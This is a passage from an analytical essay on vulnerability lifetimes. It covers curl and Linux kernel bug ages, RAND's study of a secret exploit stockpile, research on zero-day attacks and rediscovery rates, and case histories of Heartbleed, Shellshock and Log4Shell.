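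Many of the newly found vulnerabilities were very old. In March 2026 Stenberg, who posts on social media as bagder, reported one that had been in the code for 24.97 years. In late April, bagder (2026) listed eight new CVEs, including four flaws more than 20 years old. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had lasted longer than the March record. It could let an attacker get past authentication in some programs that use the library. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* traces it to version 7.7, released on 22 March 2001. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, points out that the 20 longest-lived vulnerabilities in curl had by then all lasted more than 20 years.

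The typical age of a flaw has changed much less than the record ages. In June 2026 the median was still over six years and the mean over eight. Stenberg expects the flood of reports to end eventually and suggests that a steep fall in the median age of new reports would be an early sign, but he had not yet seen one. The 18 flaws fixed in June did lower the overall median, so more than half of them must have been younger than that median, even though one was the oldest ever found. The overall median changes slowly because it covers every flaw since the project began.

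Stenberg also counts the vulnerabilities now known to have been in each curl release, which gives another view of the same delay. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* reported 87 for a release from the end of 2013. Less than a year later, *A curl mountain movie* (2026) reported that the worst release, version 7.34.0, had 101 of the 206 known vulnerabilities. Newer releases have much lower counts, but Stenberg expects the figures for at least the last six to ten years to change as people find more vulnerabilities.

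The ages in curl's records may be somewhat too high because, twenty years ago, the project fixed many smaller security problems as ordinary bugs and did not list them as vulnerabilities. A flaw introduced in 2003 could therefore be missing from the list if it was fixed in 2004, but would be included if it was fixed in 2026. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, in late 2026 the maintainers were again treating more of the least serious reports as plain bugs, which makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

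### Ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel

Qu's mean lifetime of 2.1 years and median of 0.7 for kernel bugs are much lower than the 4.7 and 3.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for vulnerabilities in the same kernel. Her results come from a blog post without peer review, but the difference may be real. Her 125,183 pairs of bug-introducing and bug-fixing commits cover bugs of every kind, and only 158 pairs had a CVE number. Developers find many ordinary bugs within months, often before the faulty code reaches users, and until 2024 few such bugs received a CVE. Her figures describe kernel bugs in general and would understate how long vulnerabilities stay hidden.

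The measured lifetime also depends on which years are sampled. Qu first looked only at fixes from 2025, where the mean was 2.8 years and the median 1.0. She considers that sample biased because it includes a backlog of old bugs. It is arguably the better sample for estimating the age of the bugs developers fix now, because the full sample includes many fixes from years when the Git history was too short to contain a 15-year-old bug.

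Lifetimes also vary within the kernel. Bugs in the code for CAN, a network used in vehicles and industrial machines, last 4.2 years on average. Those in the graphics code last 1.4 years, and those in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, last 1.1. Qu suggests that CAN gets less testing because fewer people use it, while the graphics and BPF code have dedicated fuzzing.

In a second post, *Who Writes the Bugs?*, Qu (2026) compares bugs by who fixed them. Bugs fixed by their original author had lasted 0.88 years, against 2.59 years for those fixed by someone else. She concludes that keeping authors responsible for their code could shorten lifetimes considerably. The figures do not establish this, because the author of a ten-year-old bug may no longer work on the kernel. Someone else then has to fix it, however good the author was at finding mistakes.

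The developer Patrick McHardy introduced the 19-year-old flaw in the kernel's list of network connections while fixing a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. He removed a line that released a connection record but left the line that marked it as in use. As a result, the kernel lost memory and could wait indefinitely when shutting down a container, an isolated environment for running programs.

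Incomplete repairs make lifetimes harder to define. Qu describes network-filtering code from January 2020 that did not properly check the lengths of some fields. A developer noticed this in January 2024 and added a check, although he had not managed to cause a crash. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check, and a second fix followed. The flaw lasted four years if the first fix counts and five if only the second does. If the second fix's tag named the first fix as the source of the bug, the data would show a lifetime of one year.

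### Are developers finding bugs faster?

Qu interprets the rising share of kernel bugs found within a year as real progress. The share of zero for 2010 is not a useful baseline because it reflects missing "Fixes:" tags, but her figures for later years are more informative. Multiplying each year's share by its number of bugs gives the approximate number found within a year.

| Year introduced | Share found within a year | Found within a year | Found later |
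|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 31% | 1,240 | 2,750 |
| 2018 | 54% | 6,120 | 5,210 |
| 2022 | 69% | 7,650 | 3,440 |

Developers fixed the 2014 bugs they found within a year by the end of 2015, when the tag was still fairly new. They fixed the slower ones over the following decade, when the tag was more common. If the true share found within a year was also 69 per cent for 2014, the 2,750 slower bugs would imply about 6,130 quick ones, but the data contain only 1,240. Developers would have to have tagged quick fixes only a fifth as often as later ones, which is a large difference but possible for a new convention. Without the tagging rate for each year, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 31 per cent is real.

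Tagging was better established by 2018, so comparing that year with 2022 is safer. The main problem is that developers have had four fewer years to find the 2022 bugs that take more than a year to find. If there turn out to be as many of these as for 2018, the share of 2022 bugs found within a year will fall from 69 to 59 per cent. That would still be a small improvement on 2018's 54 per cent, though more complete tagging could explain part of it.

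### Do some kinds of bug hide longer?

A race condition is a bug that appears only when two operations happen to run in the wrong order. In Qu's data, race conditions last the longest of the bug types she names, with a mean of 5.1 years and a median of 2.6. Deadlocks and null dereferences, in which a program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything, each last 2.2 years on average. She reasons that a race may need precise timing that occurs once in a million runs. A deadlock stops the system, so somebody is likely to notice it.

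Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a vulnerability's type does not affect its lifetime within a project. They sorted vulnerabilities into six categories and found clear differences in the pooled data, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Firefox or Chromium alone. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data comes from how the groups are mixed. For example, if vulnerabilities lasted longer in tcpdump than in Chromium, and tcpdump had mostly memory errors while Chromium had mostly other kinds, memory errors would appear to last longer overall even if they were no harder to find in either program.

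That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a test that detects no difference does not show that there is none, especially when lifetimes vary this widely. In Linux, vulnerabilities involving concurrency, the category that includes races, had the longest mean lifetime, at 1,905 days, and failures to check input had the shortest, at 1,535 days. But concurrency had the shortest mean in Chromium and fell in the middle in Firefox. The result does rule out the claim that the differences in the pooled data show some types to be harder to find in every project.

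Qu's evidence has other weaknesses. She identified types by searching commit messages for keywords, and in *Who Writes the Bugs?* she reports that about 68,000 bugs had no identifiable type. The eight types in her first post have a combined average lifetime of about 2.9 years, compared with 2.1 for all bugs, so bugs described precisely enough to classify tend to be older. It is therefore fairer to compare races with other named types, which reduces the gap but leaves it large. Some of the races may also be theoretical, since a message such as "fix possible race" does not mean that anyone saw the failure.

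The two studies may both be right, because they cover different stages of a bug's life. Half of the null dereferences in Qu's data were gone within about eight months. Many of these would never have become CVEs, and Alexopoulos and colleagues limit their finding to flaws that remain after release. A bug's type could strongly affect whether developers catch it early, but have much less effect on how long it lasts if they miss it.

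On balance, the Linux evidence supports Qu. Her dataset includes 1,188 races, their mean lifetime is more than twice that of deadlocks, and the vulnerability data weakly support the same conclusion. But she did not separate the effect of a bug's type from that of its location. If races are more common in networking code, where all kinds of bugs last longer, Simpson's paradox could affect comparisons within the kernel too. Qu has published her data, so other researchers could test this by comparing races with other bugs in the same part of the kernel.

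## Zero-days known only to a few

Outsiders cannot trace a flaw in Windows or Adobe Reader to the commit that introduced it, because Microsoft and Adobe do not publish the code or its history. Governments, their contractors and criminals all collect vulnerabilities in these products, which lose most of their value to the collectors once they become public.

A group with a secret collection of flaws knows when it found each one and can watch for the day somebody else publishes it. The time between those dates differs from the lifetimes discussed so far because it starts when the group finds the flaw. For the invented vulnerability in the table of dates, the private finder would record 25 months and leave out the first five years.

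### One group's stock of exploits

Ablon and Bogart analysed a record of this kind in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The record came from a group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The record runs from 2002 to March 2016 and lists 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of one or more vulnerabilities. It leaves out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

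Much of the affected software is commercial. Ablon's conference slides, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, list 123 exploits for closed-source software, 74 for open-source software, and ten that are mixed or unclassified. Of these exploits, 55 target Microsoft products and 39 target Linux.

By the end of the study, the 207 exploits had met different fates:

| Status | Exploits |
|---|---|
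| Still secret, in software that its maker maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintains | 13 |
| Someone else found the flaw and an official notice or fix followed | 69 |
| Someone else described the flaw in public as an ordinary bug | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself | 8 |
| Developers removed the flaw by chance while revising the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Commit histories rarely reveal accidental removals like these 21, but BUSBY could notice them because its exploits no longer worked on the current version. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart in interviews that most of their exploits stopped working because of ordinary code changes, and fewer because of rediscovery. BUSBY's own counts show the opposite pattern, with 75 flaws found by others and 21 removed by chance.

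### How long the exploits lasted

For the survival analysis, Ablon and Bogart kept 127 exploits with a known date of discovery. Other people had found and published 63 of them, and the remaining 64 were still secret in maintained software. Ablon and Bogart treated these 64 as right-censored and used the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The median life was 5.07 years from private discovery, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53.

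Because so many exploits were still secret, the survival curve never reached zero, and the mean life can't be calculated without the whole curve. Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted an exponential distribution, which gave a mean of 6.9 years. For an exponential, the estimate is the total time all the exploits were under observation divided by the number that others found. With 63 discoveries, a mean of 6.9 years implies about 435 years of observation, or 3.4 years per exploit. The estimated mean life is thus twice as long as BUSBY had held the average exploit and, unlike the median, it depends on the rate of discovery staying much the same later on.

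The exponential distribution fits the data fairly well, although it predicts that a quarter of the exploits would be gone after two years, and they were actually gone after a year and a half. The faster early losses may again be because some flaws are easier to find than others.

The range of 5.39 to 8.84 years is a confidence interval for the average life of an exploit. The report's summary misreads it as the likely range for any given exploit. Individual lives vary so much that, on the fitted curve, only about 18 per cent would fall within it.

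Even so, 6.9 years exceeds the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for open-source vulnerabilities, although the count for BUSBY's exploits started later. The figure is higher partly because their study could include only flaws that somebody had found and fixed, while half of the exploits in the RAND analysis were still secret. The kind of flaw that BUSBY collected may explain the rest of the difference.

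### Open and closed software

Ablon and Bogart tested whether an exploit's lifespan varied with the type of flaw, the platform, whether the code was open or closed source, and the kind of access the exploit needed. They found no statistically significant differences. Exploits had an estimated mean life of 6.93 years for closed-source software and 6.51 years for open-source software. This is some of the only direct evidence on whether publishing code exposes its flaws sooner, and it shows no sign of a large effect. But the confidence intervals run from roughly four and a half to nine and a half years in both groups, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a couple of years.

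Mean exploit life also did not differ significantly between platforms. It was 8.62 years for Linux and 6.36 for Windows, with widely overlapping intervals. Only 63 discoveries were divided among all these categories, and Ablon and Bogart say that the lack of a significant result may come from too little data.

A former manager of exploit developers suggested to Ablon and Bogart that a flaw is most likely to last if it belongs to a class that other researchers have already examined thoroughly. This is plausible, since a flaw that several competent people have missed is probably hard to find. Ablon and Bogart could not test the idea because BUSBY's record had no measure of earlier searches.

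### Two answers to the yearly rate

The RAND study's most quoted figure for the chance that others will find a secret flaw within a year is 5.7 per cent. To get it, Ablon and Bogart divided the record into periods of 365 days. At the end of each period, they calculated the share of the stock of exploits that had become public, removed those exploits and carried the others forward. The median share was 5.76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so the years differed greatly. For periods of 90 days, the median was 0.87 per cent. Treating all 14 years as one period gave about 40 per cent, which appears to include the eight exploits that BUSBY itself had disclosed. Without them, the share is 36 per cent.

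The yearly figure is hard to reconcile with the survival analysis in the same report. If exploits have a mean life of 6.9 years and a constant chance of discovery, about 13.5 per cent of them should become public each year. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which does not assume a constant chance, shows that a quarter became public within 18 months.

The method of counting explains much of the gap. The 5.76 per cent is a share of the whole stock, including exploits of uncertain status and those that a code revision had already disabled. Other people had only weeks to find an exploit that BUSBY acquired late in a period. Taking the median also plays down years with many discoveries. For 30-day periods, the median is zero even though other people kept finding BUSBY's flaws.

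The survival curve gives a better estimate for a single flaw in maintained software, and its first-year risk is more than twice the usual figure.

### What one group's choices can show

BUSBY's record shows that a skilled group can keep flaws in widely used products secret for many years. But it cannot establish how long a typical vulnerability lasts, because BUSBY looked for flaws it could turn into working exploits for its customers, and those probably differ from the flaws an ordinary tester reports.

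The choice of 127 exploits also affects the result. BUSBY had disclosed some of the eight flaws in the table because it realised that someone else was about to find them, and leaving these out makes the average life too long. Seven exploits built on purchased flaws are also missing, because nobody had recorded when the sellers found the flaws. All seven had become public, after less than a year and a half on average. Leaving out the 20 to 30 exploits withheld from the study probably pulls the average the other way, since they were mostly recent and many were presumably still secret. An exploit that relies on several flaws also counts as dead when someone finds one of them, so the flaws may last longer than the exploit.

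A larger difficulty is that "still secret" means only that nobody has published the flaw. Another government may also have found it and kept quiet. Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how often two rival stocks overlap, but they could compare BUSBY's stock only with public knowledge. This comparison assumes that the public finds much the same flaws as a rival would, which they call a weak assumption. Several groups could therefore have known about some of the 64 surviving exploits, and the average time to a second discovery must be shorter than the average time to publication.

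### Attacks before disclosure

Attacks that exploit a flaw leave traces on victims' computers, and these can later reveal a period when the flaw was secret. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched for such traces in data from Symantec, the antivirus company where they worked. Since February 2008, Symantec had recorded the programs downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share this information. It recorded both harmless and harmful programs, so the data included malicious files that nobody had recognised at the time.

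Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows and in programs that run on it, and found the malicious software that Symantec had linked to each. They took the digital fingerprints of the individual files from antivirus reports and looked for them in the download record. If a file had reached a computer before the flaw it exploited became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

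Bilge and Dumitras found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, mostly in Microsoft and Adobe products. Eleven had no public record of zero-day use. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a reported median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. The mean is best treated as approximate, because the intervals between the start and disclosure dates they list for the 18 flaws average about 360 days.

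Public databases did not show these periods. They listed an exploit release date for only four of the 18 cases, and each was within a day of the disclosure, so anyone relying on those dates would have concluded that attackers had no head start.

Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and four appeared on only one machine each. Their small reach helps explain how they went unnoticed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 as other criminals began to use the same flaws.

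The durations are minimums, because an attack may have started earlier on computers outside the sample. Two of the 18 attacks, including the 30-month one, first appear in the first half of February 2008, the month the download record begins, so both could be older. The flaw used in the 30-month attack later became known through Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme.

The method missed 24 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's own analysts had reported, for reasons such as the attack coming through a website or the malicious file changing from one victim to the next. It also started from disclosed flaws, so it could not find zero-days that were still secret in early 2012.

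These limits account for some of the difference between 8 months in this study and 5 years at BUSBY. With about four years of records, Bilge and Dumitras could not have observed a flaw that stayed secret for seven years. They also measure from the first visible attack, while the BUSBY figure starts at discovery, and an owner may hold a flaw for years before using it. Using a flaw probably shortens the time it stays secret, because attacks give defenders something to find. The exploit developers in the RAND study did not believe that any of their exploits had been exposed that way, but they seldom knew what their customers did with them.

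### The dispute over rediscovery

The United States government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. The chance of rediscovery is central to that decision, since keeping a flaw secret when others will soon find it leaves the public exposed for little gain. Two parties sometimes find an old flaw at almost the same time, as with Heartbleed in 2014, but single cases don't show how often this happens.

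In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris tried to estimate from bug reports how often different people find the same flaw. When two people report the same flaw, the project normally marks the second report as a duplicate, so they could use the share of flaws with duplicates as an estimate. Earlier estimates of this rediscovery rate had ranged from 1 to 9 per cent. For one of them, Andy Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that the company had credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of flaws.

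The first version of *Taking Stock* appeared in July 2017 with much higher figures. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, reported that this version covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put rediscovery within a year at 15 to 20 per cent. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* compared this with RAND's figure of roughly 6 per cent. In the original abstract, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the National Security Agency (NSA) held, and suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might come from the rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret.

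Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had been wrong to trust the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, had generated many of the duplicates, and others were repeated reports from the same person. Neither kind shows that a second party found the flaw independently. Herr and Schneier also withdrew their claim about the NSA, because nobody outside the agency knows which flaws it would want to keep.

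The team then went through the Chrome reports by hand and counted a duplicate only when two different parties were involved. The figures continued to move. These are the rates that Herr, Ablon and colleagues showed at a joint conference panel, next to those in the revised paper of October 2017:

| Software | Panel slides | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 17.1% | 14.0% |
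| Android | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| All data | 10.1% | 12.7% |

The data also included 85 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL, only two of which had duplicates in the version on the slides. The revised paper covers about 2,600 vulnerabilities in all, far fewer than the first version.

The rediscovery rate for Chrome rose by three quarters between the two versions, so it depends heavily on how people code the reports. Herr and colleagues still count a flaw as rediscovered if an outsider reported it and Google's ClusterFuzz system also found it, which is debatable. They argue that ClusterFuzz is a genuine finder because Google built it to find flaws before attackers do. That is reasonable for measuring how soon a flaw in Chrome will come to light, but less so for products whose makers have no such system.

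The revision lowered the first version's estimate of how common duplicates are in these projects, but it kept the main finding that they are more common than older estimates suggested.

### Why public reports and secret stocks differ

Newspapers compared Herr and colleagues' 15 to 20 per cent with the 6 per cent for BUSBY's exploits as if both measured the same thing. After the revision, the comparison was between 12.7 and 5.7 per cent. On the survival curve, BUSBY's exploits became public at about 13.5 per cent a year. This is close to Herr and colleagues' revised figure, but partly by coincidence, because the two percentages cover different periods and different flaws.

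Developers soon fix a flaw reported in a public bug tracker, and after that nobody is likely to report it again. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If a flaw has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each month, the expected share of duplicates is 10 per cent when developers fix it after one month and 72 per cent when they take a year. The share in a bug tracker therefore depends on how quickly developers fix flaws, and would probably be higher if they were slower. Developers don't get to fix a flaw held in a secret stockpile, so others have years to find it.

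The ease of finding the flaws has the opposite effect. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws to earn rewards, often in the same new code, and they tend to find the easier ones first. Two reports of the same flaw in one month may reflect a recent mistake that any competent tester would notice. BUSBY's flaws had to be useful to its customers, and its researchers may have used different methods to find them. One cannot simply extend a bug tracker's first-month rate to a whole year, because the flaws that remain after a month are probably harder to find.

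In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the NSA, giving outsiders a glimpse of a government's actual stock of vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. They warn against reading much into this 20 per cent rediscovery rate, since nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the stock.

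Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate of rediscovery has two possible explanations. The flaws may be very hard to find, or there may be so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true, but in the second case, years without rediscovery would suggest that many flaws are still hidden.

The rate of rediscovery can also change with the searchers' methods. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could be rediscovered often if several groups searched in the same way. Their data end in 2016, before anyone could search code with large language models. Many people now do so, often with similar models and on the same projects, as the many reports to curl show. By Ablon and Bogart's reasoning, flaws that those models can find should now stay secret for less time than BUSBY's did, while flaws the models can't find may stay secret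 as long as before.

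## Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell

Commit histories and secret stockpiles show how long flaws last but reveal little about why so many people miss them. Three famous vulnerabilities are better documented. Heartbleed lasted for a little over two years, Shellshock for 25 and Log4Shell for eight, all in public code that ran on a great many servers.

### Heartbleed: a missing length check

Web servers and other programs use the OpenSSL library to encrypt connections with the TLS protocol. TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one side check whether the other is still there. One computer sends a short piece of text and a number giving its length, and the other sends the same text back.

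OpenSSL copied as many bytes into its reply as the request claimed to contain, without comparing that number with the size of the message that had arrived. If the number was too large, the copy ran on into whatever lay next in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes of it. This could include passwords or the private key that a server uses to prove its identity. The repair, as Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016) show in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, was a single comparison. In simplified form:

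```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > record_length)
    return 0;    /* discard the message */
```

Here `payload` is the claimed length of the text. The other numbers account for the message type, the length field and the padding that every heartbeat must include.

The German developer Robin Seggelmann wrote the feature, and Stephen Henson of the OpenSSL team reviewed it and added it to the code on New Year's Eve 2011. Neither noticed the missing check. The feature shipped in March 2012. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) suggests that perhaps nobody else studied the code before other companies built it into their products. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first.

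Heartbleed rarely caused problems that users would notice. Ordinary programs stated the correct length of each heartbeat message, so they got the correct reply. Even a false length seldom crashed the server, because reading past the end of a buffer doesn't change the memory. Few people used heartbeats, since ordinary web connections have another way to check that the other side is still there.

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. On 2 April the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently with a new extension to its fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs and monitors it for problems. OpenSSL's developers released the fix on 7 April, after learning of the second discovery. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017) quotes Mark Cox of OpenSSL, who thought the coincidence made it riskier to leave the flaw unpatched.

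Two discoveries within 12 days, after two years without any, may be less of a coincidence than they seem. They were close together partly because a second discovery could only be independent if it came before the public announcement, 17 days after the first. More people may also have been looking, because a serious flaw in Apple's TLS code had become public that February and could have drawn attention to other TLS software.

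### Why the tools and tests missed it

Heartbleed was caused by reading past the end of a buffer, one of the best-known mistakes in C. Several companies sell static analysers, which examine code without running it, to find such mistakes. But Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, reports that the leading commercial products would not have found Heartbleed as people normally used them. Miller and colleagues ran several tools on the vulnerable code, and none detected the flaw.

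To find Heartbleed, an analyser has to detect that the length in the heartbeat message comes from an outside source. The usual technique is taint analysis, which marks outside data as untrusted, follows it through the program and warns if it reaches a risky operation unchecked. This is difficult in OpenSSL because data passes through several layers of code, and some of the functions to call are selected only while the program is running. Analysers also suppress uncertain warnings to limit false alarms.

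The analyser Coverity now treats a number whose bytes have been swapped as a sign of data from outside the program. Numbers sent over a network usually have their bytes in the opposite order from the one most processors use, so the receiving program has to swap them. Programs rarely swap bytes for any other reason. Black Duck's *detecting heartbleed with static analysis* presents this rule and reports that it detects Heartbleed.

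GrammaTech, which makes the analyser CodeSonar, was already working on a warning based on tracing outside data from its actual source. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* describes a test of the unfinished version on only the part of OpenSSL that contained the flaw, because the whole library was too complicated to handle easily. Wheeler gives this result little credit, since anyone who knows where a flaw is doesn't need a tool to find it. Coverity's rule also came after the flaw was known, so neither result shows how well the tools would find the next such flaw.

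A free analyser called CQual++ may have been able to find Heartbleed all along. The evidence is one anonymous report from a government laboratory, whose author found the tool hard to run and its results hard to interpret.

Testing missed Heartbleed because developers mostly test that correct input gives correct output. Testing two TLS programs against each other has the same weakness, because both are written to follow the standard. Tests that ran every line of OpenSSL would not have helped either, because the mistake was a missing line. Wheeler argues that thorough tests with invalid input, including wrong lengths, would have found the flaw immediately.

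Ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to find Heartbleed because most fuzzers look for crashes. A sanitizer makes a program stop visibly on a memory error that would otherwise go unnoticed. AddressSanitizer, which does this for reads outside a buffer, had been available since 2012.

Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tested the last version of OpenSSL vulnerable to Heartbleed with the fuzzer american fuzzy lop (AFL) and AddressSanitizer. He wrote a small program that connected two instances of OpenSSL to each other and saved their messages as files. AFL then repeatedly altered the first message, keeping any variation that made the program run new code. After about six hours on his test machine, AddressSanitizer stopped the program at the faulty memory copy. AFL had no information about the heartbeat feature or the TLS protocol.

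Böck tried not to use what he knew about the flaw, but he knew there was one to find. Somebody testing OpenSSL in 2012 might have started with another part of it or given up after an hour. AFL was also little known when Heartbleed became public, and Böck had failed to make an earlier version of AFL work with AddressSanitizer. His experiment shows that automatic testing could find the flaw with little effort by 2015, and that a more determined effort might have found it earlier.

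In a message signed "mz", AFL's author, Michal Zalewski (2015), wondered why nobody had used it this way sooner and asked whether the setup had been too counterintuitive. He doubted commercial vendors who said they had no time for open-source projects, since finding a flaw like this would have brought them valuable publicity. Google later began fuzzing open-source projects continuously on a large scale.

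### Did anyone use Heartbleed before April 2014?

A Heartbleed attack left nothing unusual in a web server's ordinary logs, so investigators needed full recordings of network traffic to detect one. Durumeric and colleagues had recordings from three research networks and from a decoy server on Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt to exploit the flaw before its disclosure, and the first came less than 22 hours afterwards. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, two thirds of them from a single public scanning service.

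This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods. But the four sources together covered at most about 235 of the 754 days between release and disclosure. The longest-running research network had recordings from early 2012, early 2013 and the first months of 2014, and the decoy began in November 2013. An attacker who chose a few valuable targets would probably not have appeared in the recordings.

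There is little evidence that attackers used Heartbleed before its disclosure in April 2014. LinuxSecurity's *Heartbleed Exploitation*, a repost of an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, discusses two reported traces of attacks from months earlier, one of which soon looked like a possible false alarm. The United States government denied having known of the flaw, but it would have had reason to deny this even if it had been exploiting the flaw. Widespread use before the disclosure therefore seems unlikely, but a few targeted attacks remain possible.

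### Shellshock: a convenience from 1989

Bash is a shell, a program that reads and runs commands. It is standard on many Linux systems, where other programs also start it in the background. In August 1989 its author, Brian Fox, added a way for one copy of bash to pass a function, a named series of commands, to another copy that it started. The first copy put the function in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another.

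When the second copy started, it looked for variables whose text began like a function. According to *Re: Shellshock timeline* (Chazelas, 2014), it replaced the equals sign with a space and ran the result as a command. This created the function as intended, but bash also ran any commands that came after the function in the text.

In 1989 this was mostly harmless, because anyone who could set the environment variables for a new copy of bash could usually run any command anyway. In the early 1990s, web servers began to create pages by running other programs, using a convention called CGI. CGI puts details of the visitor's request, such as the browser's name, into environment variables. If the program was a bash script or started bash, text chosen by a stranger reached the code that Fox had written for a trusted user, and the stranger could run commands on the server.

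The designers of CGI had no reason to think that putting text in a variable would cause anything to run, and Fox could not have planned for CGI because it did not exist yet.

Stéphane Chazelas, who discovered the flaw, and Chet Ramey, who maintained bash, initially thought the vulnerable feature dated from around 1993. Chazelas then found its original entry in an old change log, dated 5 August 1989, and a release on 1 September. In *Re: Shellshock timeline*, Kobrin called the feature "a vulnerability in disguise" and found that Fox had advertised it online a week after the release. Without these old files, the flaw's recorded lifetime would have been about four years too short.

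Anyone could check this feature in the public code, but few people thought bash needed a security review. In *Shellshock*, Wheeler (2014) quotes Zalewski's view that auditing bash seemed no more worthwhile than auditing `uname`, a small program that prints the name of the system. Even in 2025, a participant in a mailing-list discussion with Wheeler (2025) was unsure whether anyone had ever documented how bash passed functions on.

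Chazelas found the flaw on the morning of 12 September 2014. He recalls reporting it that afternoon to Ramey and several Linux distributors and warning them that it was very serious. According to a newspaper account that Wheeler later asked him about, he had been thinking about another bash bug he had found some months before.

The flaw became public on 24 September, together with a fix that stopped bash from running commands placed after a function. Bash still read the function itself, so strangers could still send text to complicated code that nobody had designed to withstand attack. Tavis Ormandy, another security researcher, found a new flaw in that code the same day, and four more followed soon afterwards. Florian Weimer of the Linux company Red Hat wrote the lasting fix, which made bash accept functions only from variables with special names that a web visitor could not choose.

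The speed of these later discoveries suggests that the flaws survived because nobody was looking for them. In *Re: Healing the bash fork*, Zalewski (2014) thought manual review or fuzzing would probably have caught the original flaw. A fairly generic fuzzer quickly led him to several of the related ones.

Fox, still proud of his program, told *Wired* that 27 years of use before anyone found such a bug was an impressive record. Those years were good evidence that bash did what its users wanted, but they hardly tested what would happen if someone put extra commands after an exported function, because users almost never did that.

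### Log4Shell: a requested feature

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to write logs, which are records of events such as logins and errors. When a log message contained an expression in a special notation, version 2 of Log4j replaced the expression with the matching value, such as the version of Java in use. It did this even when the expression came from an outsider, for instance in a username or search term that the program was recording.

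In July 2013 a user asked Log4j's maintainers to support expressions that fetch values through JNDI, Java's standard interface for looking things up in directories, and supplied the code. The maintainers accepted it and released it that September. JNDI can contact a directory on another machine, and under some conditions the response can make the Java program load and run code from elsewhere. Anyone who could get a suitable piece of text into a log, for example by sending a chat message in the game Minecraft, could therefore choose the directory and, through it, the code that the program ran.

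Log4j's JNDI lookup worked as its requester wanted, so a test of the feature would have passed. The programmers had not omitted a check that the design called for. Ordinary users were unlikely to notice the danger because people seldom type this notation into a login form by accident. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have had to consider the new lookup together with Log4j's older behavior of searching whole messages for expressions, and with what JNDI could do when an attacker supplied the response.

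At the Black Hat conference in August 2016, the security researchers Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed that a program was open to attack if it let outsiders choose the address for a JNDI lookup. Their talk covered this class of flaw in general rather than Log4j. Somebody could have used their results to search popular Java libraries for every use of JNDI, but more than five years passed before anyone reported the flaw in Log4j. A logging library may have been an unlikely place to look, as bash was.

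Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. Cloudflare later found signs of attacks dating from 1 December. The first repair was incomplete, as it had been with bash. The next version stopped searching messages for expressions and switched JNDI off by default.

| | Heartbleed | Shellshock | Log4Shell |
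|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the code | December 2011 | August 1989 | July 2013 |
| Became public | April 2014 | September 2014 | December 2021 |
| Kind of mistake | Missing check | Text treated as commands | Unsafe combination of features |
| Dangerous since | Release | Web servers began passing outside text to bash | Release, though the method of attack became widely known only in 2016 |
| Why users saw nothing | Correct lengths got correct replies, and false ones rarely caused a crash | Normal functions had no commands after them | Normal messages rarely contained lookups |
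| Why tests saw nothing | They used valid input | The feature worked for its intended use | The feature worked as requested |
| Main obstacle to discovery | A complicated library with few reviewers | Few people thought a shell needed an audit | Nobody connected a logging library with a known attack |

### When the surroundings change

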